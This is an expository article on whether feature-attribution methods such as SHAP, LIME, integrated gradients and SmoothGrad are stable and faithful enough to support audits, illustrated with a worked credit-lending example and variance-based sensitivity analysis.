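# Whether attribution explanations are stable enough to support audits of model behavior

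## What an attribution is, and what an auditor would use it for

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's output. An attribution gives each input feature a number meant to measure how much that feature mattered to one output. The features might be the entries on a loan application, the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Developers use attributions to find bugs. Auditors would like to use them as evidence about why a model behaves as it does, which requires two separate properties, stability and faithfulness. Stability is how little an attribution changes when something that should not matter changes. Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model does when its inputs change.

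The question is most obviously pressing in finance, where rules require lenders to justify credit decisions. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 75% of firms said they already used AI. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a law firm's summary, 81% of the respondents who used AI also used some explainability method, most often feature importance or Shapley values. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) discusses how a lender might explain AI's part in a credit decision. Some researchers already use attributions as the standard for checking other explanations. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), for example, uses SHAP, one of the methods described below, to check the reasons that language models give for their own credit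 decisions. Any error in the SHAP values would carry over into an audit designed this way.

### A refused applicant

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant, and an auditor asks whether the applicant's postcode drove the refusal. The case is invented, and small enough to work by hand. The model is a function f that takes three numbers and returns a risk score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.9. The numbers are income, debt and the past default rate of the postcode area, all in standard deviations from the average, so the average applicant is (0, 0, 0):

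$$f(x) = -0.6\,x_{\text{income}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{debt}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{postcode}}$$

The applicant has a slightly low income (−0.5), slightly high debt (0.4) and a bad postcode (2). The score is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.3, and the lender rejects the application.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Here the gradient is (−0.6, 0.5, 0.4) for every applicant. Ranked by absolute value, income comes first and postcode last.

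A neural network's gradient varies with the input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient at one image as the coefficients of a linear approximation to the network near that image, and displayed it as a saliency map. The map gives each pixel the absolute derivative of the class score S (for example, the network's score for "dog") with respect to that pixel. For a color image, it takes the largest value across the red, green and blue channels: $M_{ij} = \max_c |\partial S/\partial x_{ijc}|$.

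Gradients have a blind spot, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example of it. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output depends on nothing except x. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever needs explaining (a black image, for many image models):

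$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For each feature, integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change between the two. In practice this takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the one-feature example with a baseline of 0, x gets the full score of 1.

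With the average applicant as baseline, integrated gradients gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.8) for the refused applicant, and postcode moves from last place to first. If the baseline is instead a neighbor with average income and debt but the same postcode, whom the lender would have accepted with a score of 0.8, the attribution becomes (0.3, 0.2, 0). Both attributions are valid. The first explains why the lender treated this applicant worse than the average applicant, and the second explains why it treated the applicant worse than the neighbor.

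LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no gradient and works on any model that the auditor can run:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by switching features off at random, and run the model on each copy.
2. Weight the copies by their closeness to the original and fit a linear model with only a few features to the outputs. Its coefficients are the attribution.

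Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME put weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An auditor would want to find this kind of problem, and accuracy figures alone would not have revealed it.

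SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the features the players and the model's output the payoff:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all d features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The formula amounts to revealing the features one at a time in random order and averaging the change in output when feature i is revealed. The exact sum needs $2^d$ values of v, so software usually samples. It must also fill in the unknown features, and by default it draws them from other applicants as though the features were independent. For a linear model, each feature's attribution is then its coefficient times its distance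 from its mean, which again gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.8) here.

SHAP and integrated gradients can give different scores on more complicated functions. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either is somewhat subjective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. An attribution has d unknown scores, and a single prediction is not enough to determine them. Researchers add axioms to narrow the choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that there are counterexamples to the 2017 claims that integrated gradients was the unique solution, and they supply four sets of axioms that do single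 it out within a class of methods. This gives an auditor a reason to choose integrated gradients only if the auditor wants the properties that one of those sets requires.

### Four audit claims

An audit claim is a specific statement about a model's behavior that an auditor must support or reject. The lender's auditor might want to establish any of these:

1. This feature drove this decision (postcode drove the refusal).
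2. The model does not use feature Z (the model ignores postcode).
3. Feature A matters more than feature B (income matters more than postcode).
4. The model's reasons have not changed since the last version.

The claim that postcode drove the refusal compares the applicant with a baseline, so the baseline has to fit the auditor's question. The attribution also has to be faithful, meaning that giving the applicant the baseline's postcode should change the score by about the amount attributed. In the linear model, the change matches the attribution exactly. The score falls from 1.3 to 0.5, and the lender would have accepted. This match breaks down when two inputs interact, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a zero baseline, each feature is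 attributed ½, but resetting either one alone lowers the output from 1 to 0. The paper also warns against reading an attribution as the effect of a one-unit change. That reading fails even for the linear model, where postcode's attribution is 0.8 but a one-unit change in postcode changes the score by 0.4. The stronger claim that postcode caused the refusal requires assumptions about how the features are related in the world, since someone who moves house may change more than a postcode.

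The claim that the model ignores postcode covers every applicant. A score of zero for one applicant is weak evidence for it, as the flat function above shows, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that a locally faithful explanation need not be faithful globally. A single non-zero score can refute the claim, but only if the method reliably gives zero to unused features. Integrated gradients does, but whether SHAP does depends on how it fills in the unknown features. Suppose postcode and income each determine the other, and the model uses only income. If SHAP infers the missing income from the known postcode, postcode gets half the credit for an output it didn't affect; if SHAP draws income independently, postcode gets none. An auditor who can run the model freely might do better here to skip attribution and change the postcode on a few thousand applications.

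Attribution scores can rank inputs only if they share a common scale and differ by more than their error. Gradients depend on units, so recording income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds makes its derivative a thousand times larger. Even in standardized units, income ranked above postcode by gradient and below it by integrated gradients. Both rankings were correct, because a small shift in income moves the score more than an equal shift in postcode, but this applicant's postcode is much further from the average. The auditor also has to say whether "matters more" refers to one applicant or the whole population of applicants. Sobol indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs, apply to the population.

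To check a claim that nothing has changed, an auditor needs attributions from both models on the same inputs and with the same settings. The auditor needs to know how much attributions vary when the lender retrains the same model, or else every update will look like a change of reasons. Attributions must also change when the model's reasons change. Lundberg and Lee's consistency property partly guarantees this. If a feature's contribution in the new model is at least as large as in the old one, whatever other features are present, its SHAP value cannot fall. This rules out one kind of misleading drop, but two quite different models could still have matching scores on the applicants the auditor happened to test.

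### What can vary, and what should

"Stable" means little until one says what changed. There are five candidates.

- The sampling seed. LIME draws random copies and SHAP software random subsets or orderings, so two runs on the same model and applicant can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME fairly robust to this because of its weighting; *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), on credit risk, describes its explanations as unstable across runs. A plain gradient has no seed.
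- The input. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered images imperceptibly, kept the predicted label, and got very different attributions.
- The method's settings, such as the baseline, the size of LIME's neighborhood, or the noise level in SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.
- The training run. The same data and recipe with a new random start produce a somewhat different model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examines how consistent SHAP values remain across model runs in predicting credit-card default.
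- The method itself, as when one auditor uses SHAP and another integrated gradients.

Only the seed should never matter. Changing the baseline changes what the attribution measures, so the result should change too. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that SHAP and integrated gradients may disagree because they compute different quantities, whereas a single method is unstable if it orders the features differently on a second run with identical settings. The training run is harder to classify because its role depends on what is being audited. If an auditor is explaining a decision to a refused applicant, a retrained model is not the model that made that decision. If the auditor is checking a claim that a new version makes decisions for the same reasons as the old one, the difference between the versions should be compared with the variation between training runs.

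### Measuring how similar two attributions are

Spearman's rank correlation compares two attributions by ranking the features by score in each and correlating the ranks. It is 1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum_i \delta_i^2/(d(d^2-1))$, where $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. It is −0.5 between the applicant's gradient and integrated gradients with the average applicant as baseline, when features are ranked by absolute score.

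Dropping the signs matters a good deal. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared integrated-gradients maps from a trained image network with maps from the same network after they had replaced its top layers' weights with random numbers. The maps still looked alike by rank correlation when signs were ignored, but the correlation dropped to zero almost at once when signs were kept. Shared zeros can also inflate the rank correlation. *A Note about* (2018), a comment on related work by Adebayo's group, took pairs of random vectors with 784 entries, the number of pixels in a small image, and set the same half of the entries to zero in both. The rank correlation was above 0.8, even though the remaining entries were unrelated.

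Top-k overlap, which Ghorbani and colleagues use alongside rank correlation, counts how many of the k highest-scoring features two attributions share. It suits an auditor who will read only the top few reasons. The applicant's two attributions rank different features first but share one of their top two. Two random orderings of d features share on average a fraction k/d of their top k, so sharing half of the top five in a ten-feature credit model is no better than chance.

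Another measure for saliency maps is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which was designed for judging image quality. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark in two images patch by patch, and equals 1 when the images are identical. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that statistically uncorrelated maps minimize the expected absolute SSIM, so a low value may mean that the model changed or just that the maps are noisy.

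A method whose scores change with the seed cannot settle any of the four claims, because a second run might reverse the conclusion. But stability alone is not enough. An edge detector, the classical image filter that Adebayo and colleagues compared with saliency maps, returns the same map of an image whichever model is being audited. Its output is therefore stable across seeds, training runs and model versions, but carries no information about any of the models.

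## How averaging over noise works: SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad

Noise-averaging methods compute an attribution for each of many slightly altered copies of an input, then combine the results. They are meant to steady the gradient, which in a neural network can change a lot between two inputs that look the same.

The linear lending model had the same gradient everywhere, so it never had this problem. Suppose the lender replaces it with a model that has learned a small ripple in postcode:

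$$f(x) = -0.6\,x_{\text{income}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{debt}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{postcode}} + 0.02\sin(40\,x_{\text{postcode}})$$

The ripple changes the score by at most 0.02, and the lender still refuses the applicant. But the derivative with respect to postcode is now $0.4 + 0.8\cos(40\,x_{\text{postcode}})$, which swings between −0.4 and 1.2. It is 0.31 at the applicant's postcode value of 2, −0.29 at 1.95, and 1.20 at 2.04. An auditor who relied on the raw gradient would report that a worse postcode counts against one applicant and in favor of another who is almost identical.

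### SmoothGrad step by step

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging the gradient over a neighborhood of the input:

1. Make n copies of the input. To every feature of every copy, add an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient at each copy.
3. Average the n gradients, feature by feature.

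$$SG_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise level σ sets the size of the neighborhood. With σ = 0.1, most copies of the applicant have a postcode value between 1.8 and 2.2, a range that contains more than two full ripples. The high and low derivatives offset each other, so the average approaches 0.40 as n grows.

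Smilkov and colleagues worked mainly with Inception v3, an image classifier. They moved in a straight line from one photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They conjectured that much of the speckle in saliency maps comes from such fluctuations, which they thought were essentially meaningless. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, although the ideal level varied from image to image. They saw little further change beyond 50 samples.

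The SmoothGrad paper judged its maps by eye, because there was no ground truth to compare them with. It considered whether the highlights fell on the object, and whether the maps for two objects in one image highlighted different places. On a random sample of 200 images, it found SmoothGrad more coherent than either the raw gradient or integrated gradients. These criteria favor maps that match a person's idea of what matters, so an accurate map would look bad if the network recognized gazelles by the grass behind them.

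Smilkov and colleagues admitted that the speckle might accurately reflect the network, with scattered pixels central to its decision. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists this as one of three competing hypotheses. The others are that the gradient fluctuates meaninglessly, and that important features have small gradients because the score has leveled off. The question was still open in 2025, when *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* applied SmoothGrad to a new kind of attribution and called it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model. In the lending model, the ripple is real, so the raw derivative correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in postcode, while the average describes the effect of changes of about 0.1 or more. An auditor asking about a move to another neighborhood would want the average.

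The 2017 settings are not always the best. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested attributions on computer-generated scenes and found that SmoothGrad did best with 300 samples and a noise level of 0.05.

### Squares and variances of the same gradients

Two other methods start from the same n noisy gradients. SmoothGrad-squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. Writing $g_{ik}$ for feature i's derivative at copy k:

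$$SG^2_i = \frac1n\sum_k g_{ik}^2,\qquad \mathrm{VarGrad}_i=\frac1n\sum_k\big(g_{ik}-SG_i\big)^2 = SG^2_i-(SG_i)^2$$

Here $SG^2_i$ denotes the average of the squares, and $(SG_i)^2$ denotes the square of the average. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes SmoothGrad-squared as an unpublished variant that was nonetheless the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code. An auditor given a "SmoothGrad" map should therefore ask which version produced it. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) describes VarGrad as a variance analog of SmoothGrad. Both SmoothGrad and VarGrad remain in use. For instance, *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) applies them to weather-forecasting models.

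The choice between them matters a good deal for the refused applicant. These are the values that each method approaches with many copies and σ = 0.1:

| Method | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Average of absolute gradients | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

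Postcode ranks last by size of score under SmoothGrad, second if one takes absolute values before averaging, and first under SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad. Income has the steepest consistent effect, but VarGrad gives it a score of zero because its derivative is the same at every noisy copy. A VarGrad score of zero is therefore not evidence that a model ignores a feature. Squaring discards the sign, so an auditor cannot tell from SmoothGrad-squared whether a worse postcode raised or lowered the model's score.

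SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad often give nearly the same result on images. Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient, so subtracting the square of the mean changes little. A pixel's derivative tends to change sign from one noisy copy to the next, which keeps the mean small. Derivatives in a credit model are more likely to keep their sign, so an auditor should not expect the two methods to agree as closely there.

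Squaring does help an auditor in one way, by keeping gradients of opposite sign from cancelling. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the raw gradient is zero, and SmoothGrad also approaches zero because positive slopes on one side cancel negative slopes on the other. SmoothGrad-squared approaches 4σ², which correctly shows that the output depends on x. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prefer squared gradients partly because an average of signed gradients over symmetric noise misses the part of a function that is symmetric about the input.

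### The function that SmoothGrad explains

SmoothGrad has an exact interpretation. Define a smoothed model whose output at x is the original model's average output over the noisy copies:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \nabla f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The second equation holds because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. SmoothGrad estimates its right-hand side. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, state the result as an equivalence between SmoothGrad on one model and the plain gradient of another. Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the gradient not grow faster than a polynomial. The function must also have no jumps, but it can have sharp corners. This matters because many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) and so have a corner at zero.

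The function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), has a gradient of zero at x = 2. With σ = 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad approaches 0.16. The smoothed model has no completely flat part. With σ = 0.1, however, hardly any copies fall below 1 and the score is effectively zero, so SmoothGrad corrects the zero gradient only when the noise is wide enough to reach the sloped part of the function.

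Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* that SmoothGrad's average is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed model's gradient and, with more samples, converges to it rather than to the original gradient. The limit depends on the shape and width (σ) of the noise, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) derives the same dependence on σ. A larger σ generally gives a steadier attribution that is further from the original gradient.

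The model $f$ refused the applicant, but SmoothGrad explains the smoothed model $f_\sigma$. In this case the substitution is harmless, because smoothing changes the score by at most about 0.02. It may not be harmless for an image classifier. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiseGrad* that the recommended 10–20% noise is enough to push images across the decision boundary, with a significant loss of accuracy. An auditor can check whether smoothing changes the decision with little extra computation, because obtaining the gradients already requires evaluating the model at each noisy copy, and the average of those outputs estimates $f_\sigma(x)$. If the average falls on the other side of the lender's cutoff, SmoothGrad is explaining a model that would have accepted the applicant.

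Two common practices break the identity. The first is taking absolute values before averaging, which, as Sarpong and Commey point out, does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. In the table, this gives postcode a score of 0.57, while the smoothed model's slope is 0.40. An auditor who wants unsigned scores can average first and then drop the sign. The second is forcing noisy images back into the valid range of pixel values, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends. This avoids feeding the network impossible images, but the noise is no longer Gaussian for pixels near black or white.

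Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the combination of gradient and noise as a band-pass filter, which lets through only a middle range of frequencies. The derivative multiplies a ripple's height by its frequency, here turning 0.02 into 0.8. Averaging over the noise then shrinks fast ripples most, here by a factor of $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2} = e^{-8}$, where ω = 40 is the frequency. This description is right for the signed average, but SmoothGrad-squared squares the derivatives before averaging them. The ripple's positive and negative derivatives therefore cannot cancel, and direct calculation shows that it still adds 0.32 to postcode's score. The paper's similar formula for SmoothGrad-squared wrongly predicts that the noise would nearly remove the ripple.

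They also prove that SmoothGrad-squared can give contradictory results when σ changes, and this happens in the lending model. As σ shrinks toward zero, postcode's score falls from 0.48 to 0.31², or about 0.10, and postcode drops from first place to last. Plain SmoothGrad is also sensitive to σ, and *SAM* (2020) reports large changes in SmoothGrad's maps when σ moved from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3. A SmoothGrad score is incomplete without its σ, just as an integrated-gradients score is incomplete without its baseline.

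### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, concluded that it does not. They wrote the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original input and averaged over the noise. Odd powers of the noise average to zero. In more compact notation than theirs, the result for large n is

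$$SG_i \approx \partial_i f+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta\,\partial_i f+\frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,\Delta^2\,\partial_i f+\dots$$

where Δ adds up the second derivatives with respect to every feature. Seo and colleagues expected that, if SmoothGrad smoothed the gradient, the series would contain a term for the smoothing. They found the raw gradient plus higher derivatives, and no such term.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. The coefficients 1, σ²/2 and σ⁴/8 are those of the exponential $e^{\sigma^2\Delta/2}$, and applying that exponential to a function is the same as blurring it with Gaussian noise. No single term represents the smoothing because the whole series does. In the lending model, each application of Δ multiplies the ripple's cosine by −1,600, so the series for the height of the ripple in the derivative is

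$$0.8\,(1-8+32-85.3+170.7-\dots)=0.8\,e^{-8}\approx 0.0003$$

The individual terms are far larger than the ripple, but together they remove it. Adding up only the first few would give a very wrong answer.

The expansion also assumes that the model has many continuous derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so its second and higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the series reduces to the raw gradient. For the flat function at x = 2, the series therefore gives a score of 0, whereas SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives 0.16. Seo and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and reply that neural networks can approximate any smooth function. This does not help much, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. The lender's two models, for example, differ by at most 0.02 in score but by up to 0.8 in the derivative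 for postcode.

Wang and colleagues (2020) cite a result by Dombrowski and colleagues that connects SmoothGrad to softplus, a version of ReLU with the corner rounded off. In a network with one hidden layer, replacing ReLU with a suitable softplus gives a network whose plain gradient approximates SmoothGrad on the original. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses the same link in a proof about one-layer networks.

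Seo and colleagues' second conclusion, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, is true in a narrow sense. Changing the income coefficient from −0.6 to −6 would multiply the gradient for income by ten and leave its VarGrad score at zero. For small σ, the leading term of VarGrad is

$$\mathrm{VarGrad}_i\approx\sigma^2\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

which measures how quickly feature i's derivative changes as any of the features changes. So VarGrad does not depend on the gradient's value at the input itself, but it depends entirely on how the gradient varies nearby. Seo and colleagues ran no numerical test of either series, because computing so many higher derivatives for an image network is intractable.

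### Noise on the weights

NoiseGrad leaves the input alone and perturbs the model. Bykov and colleagues multiply every weight in the network by its own random number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1, compute the attribution, and average over M such networks:

$$NG_i(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial f(x;\,W\cdot\eta_m)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \eta_m\sim\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2 I)$$

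The NoiseGrad paper suggests that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from the steep region near the decision boundary. Adding noise to the weights moves the boundary toward the input, so it might have a similar effect. The paper recommends raising the noise until the network loses about 5% of its accuracy above chance. FusionGrad combines the two methods, adding noise to both the input and the weights at half the usual levels.

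One numerical test used handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so the evidence for each class had to lie on or near the digit. SmoothGrad raised the score for locating the digit from 0.73 to 0.83, and FusionGrad raised it to 0.84. The improvement in faithfulness to the network's behavior was much less clear. That score, based on a correlation between attributions and the effect of changing pixels, rose from 0.34 to 0.35 with SmoothGrad and to 0.37 with FusionGrad, while the spread was about 0.15.

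Zhou and colleagues show that NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the weights instead of the input, is also a smoothing method. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats both kinds of noise as ways to explain a smooth surrogate for the model. A surrogate with altered weights is harder for an auditor to justify, because SmoothGrad queries the model that refused the applicant, while NoiseGrad averages over networks that played no part in that decision.

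### When SmoothGrad and LIME agree

Unlike SmoothGrad, LIME needs no gradients. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a version of it, which they call C-LIME, converges to the same explanation as SmoothGrad. If a is a random copy of x, drawn from a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, both methods approach

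$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big)$$

The proof starts from the fact that least-squares regression of f(a) on a always has these coefficients when the sample is large. It then uses Stein's lemma, a standard fact about Gaussian variables, to equate cov(a, f(a)) with Σ times the expected gradient. For the refused applicant, a straight line fitted to the scores of many noisy copies would have a slope of 0.40 in postcode, the same as SmoothGrad's limit.

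The conditions exclude LIME as most people run it. The features must be continuous, both methods must use the same Gaussian noise, and the linear fit must not weight samples by distance or use a penalty to limit the number of features. LIME's default implementation also sorts features into bins first. The model itself must have no jumps. A model built from decision trees has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an auditor would learn nothing from SmoothGrad, which returns zero, but could use C-LIME, which still picks up the jumps as a slope.

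Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small neural networks trained on simulated data, on 10,503 records of Polish companies, some of which went bankrupt, and on 12,330 online shopping sessions. They discarded the categorical features. The SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations became practically equal at about 100 noisy copies, far fewer than the worst-case bounds require. SmoothGrad converged faster. Its bound on the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while C-LIME's has an extra factor of the number of features.

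An auditor who can run the model but cannot see inside it can therefore use C-LIME to estimate SmoothGrad scores. If SmoothGrad and C-LIME both rank the same feature first, their agreement does not count as two independent pieces of evidence, because with enough samples they must agree.

### An error bar from the same computation

A SmoothGrad score is an average of n independent gradients, so the usual formula for the standard error of a mean applies. The variance in that formula is VarGrad:

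$$\mathrm{SE}(SG_i)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VarGrad}_i}{n}}$$

For small n, it is better to divide by n − 1. The software only has to keep a running sum of the squared gradients alongside the sum of the gradients, which requires no extra passes through the model.

For the refused applicant's postcode, VarGrad is 0.32. With 50 copies the standard error is √(0.32/50) = 0.08, and a typical 95% interval is 0.40 ± 0.16. That interval contains 0.5, the score for debt, so 50 copies are too few to tell which of the two has the larger smoothed gradient. With 200 copies the interval narrows to 0.40 ± 0.08, which excludes 0.5, so debt ranks higher. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 copies, but a map that has stopped changing visibly may still be too noisy to rank two features.

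Other researchers have used the same statistics. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) notes that SmoothGrad reports no uncertainty and suggests the jackknife, which recomputes the average with each copy left out in turn. For a plain average, the jackknife gives the standard error above, with n − 1 in place of n. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) estimates the sampling error of a smoothed attribution from the variance of its noisy gradients. *The Explanation Game* (2019) computes intervals of this kind for sampled Shapley values.

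The error bar covers only random sampling error. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026), which uses the same mathematics to train networks, separates sampling error from the bias that smoothing introduces. For a sufficiently smooth function, this bias is of order σ², and extra samples do not reduce it. With a million copies, the applicant's postcode score would be 0.40 to two decimal places, but the model's derivative at that point would still be 0.31.

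## How variance-based sensitivity analysis works

Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variance of a model's output among its inputs and their combinations. It is older than most feature attribution methods, and researchers use it on models with uncertain inputs, such as those of rivers, climate and nuclear safety. A gradient describes the model at one point, whereas variance-based analysis covers the whole range of inputs. For the lender, it would give the share of the variation in applicants' scores that comes from postcode, but it would not explain why the lender refused a particular applicant.

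### Dividing a function and its variance

Suppose the output is Y = f(X₁, …, X_d), where the inputs vary independently and Y has a finite variance. The Sobol–Hoeffding decomposition, named after Ilya Sobol' and Wassily Hoeffding, writes the function as a sum of pieces:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots+f_{12\dots d}(x)$$

Each piece comes from an average:

1. The constant $f_0$ is the average output, E[Y].
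2. The main effect of input i is $f_i(x_i)=E[Y\mid x_i]-f_0$. To find it, hold that input at one value, average the output over all the others, and subtract the overall average.
3. The interaction of inputs i and j is $f_{ij}=E[Y\mid x_i,x_j]-f_i-f_j-f_0$, which is whatever the pair does beyond the two main effects. Larger groups of inputs work the same way.

The standard practice example is the Ishigami function, with each input uniform between −π and π:

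$$f(x)=\sin x_1+7\sin^2 x_2+0.1\,x_3^4\sin x_1$$

Over that range, sin x averages to 0 and sin² x to ½, so $f_0$ is 3.5. With x₁ held fixed, x₃⁴ averages to π⁴/5, or about 19.5, so the main effect of x₁ is 2.95 sin x₁. The main effect of x₂ is 7 sin² x₂ − 3.5. With x₃ held fixed, the positive and negative values of sin x₁ cancel, so x₃ has no main effect. The remaining term is the interaction between x₁ and x₃, which equals 0.1(x₃⁴ − 19.5) sin x₁.

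The variances of these pieces add up to the variance of Y. Each piece averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Any two different pieces have at least one input that appears in only one of them, and averaging over that input makes their product zero. The pieces are therefore uncorrelated:

$$V(Y)=\sum_i V_i+\sum_{i<j}V_{ij}+\dots+V_{12\dots d}$$

The OpenTURNS documentation page *The Ishigami function* gives exact formulas for the terms. The main effects of x₁ and x₂ contribute 4.346 and 6.125, and the interaction contributes 3.374, for a total variance of 13.845. The terms don't add up this way when inputs are correlated, as income and debt usually are.

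### First-order and total indices

The first-order index is an input's main effect as a share of the variance. The total index adds every interaction that involves the input. Writing $X_{\sim i}$ for all the inputs except i:

$$S_i=\frac{V\big(E[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{V(Y)},\qquad T_i=\frac{E\big[V(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{V(Y)}$$

The first-order index of input i is the fraction of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if the value of that input were known. The total index is the fraction that would remain, on average, if the values of all the other inputs were known. A full decomposition for d inputs has 2^d − 1 terms, or 1,023 for ten inputs, so analysts usually report only these two indices for each input.

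| Input | Gradient at the origin | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.314 | 0.558 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.244 |

At the origin, the gradient is zero for both x₂, which has the largest first-order index, and x₃, which is involved in almost a quarter of the variance. SmoothGrad also gives both variables a score of zero there, because each variable's positive and negative slopes cancel at every noise level. At the point (π/2, π/4, 0), the gradient is (0, 7, 0), so x₁ gets a score of zero despite having the largest total index.

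The indices depend heavily on the function's constants. The built-in Ishigami function in *sensobol*, a package for the statistical language R (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021), uses 2 and 1 in place of 7 and 0.1. This change lowers the first-order index of x₂ from 0.442 to 0.001. An auditor who compared the package's results with the indices for the more common constants might wrongly conclude that the package was broken.

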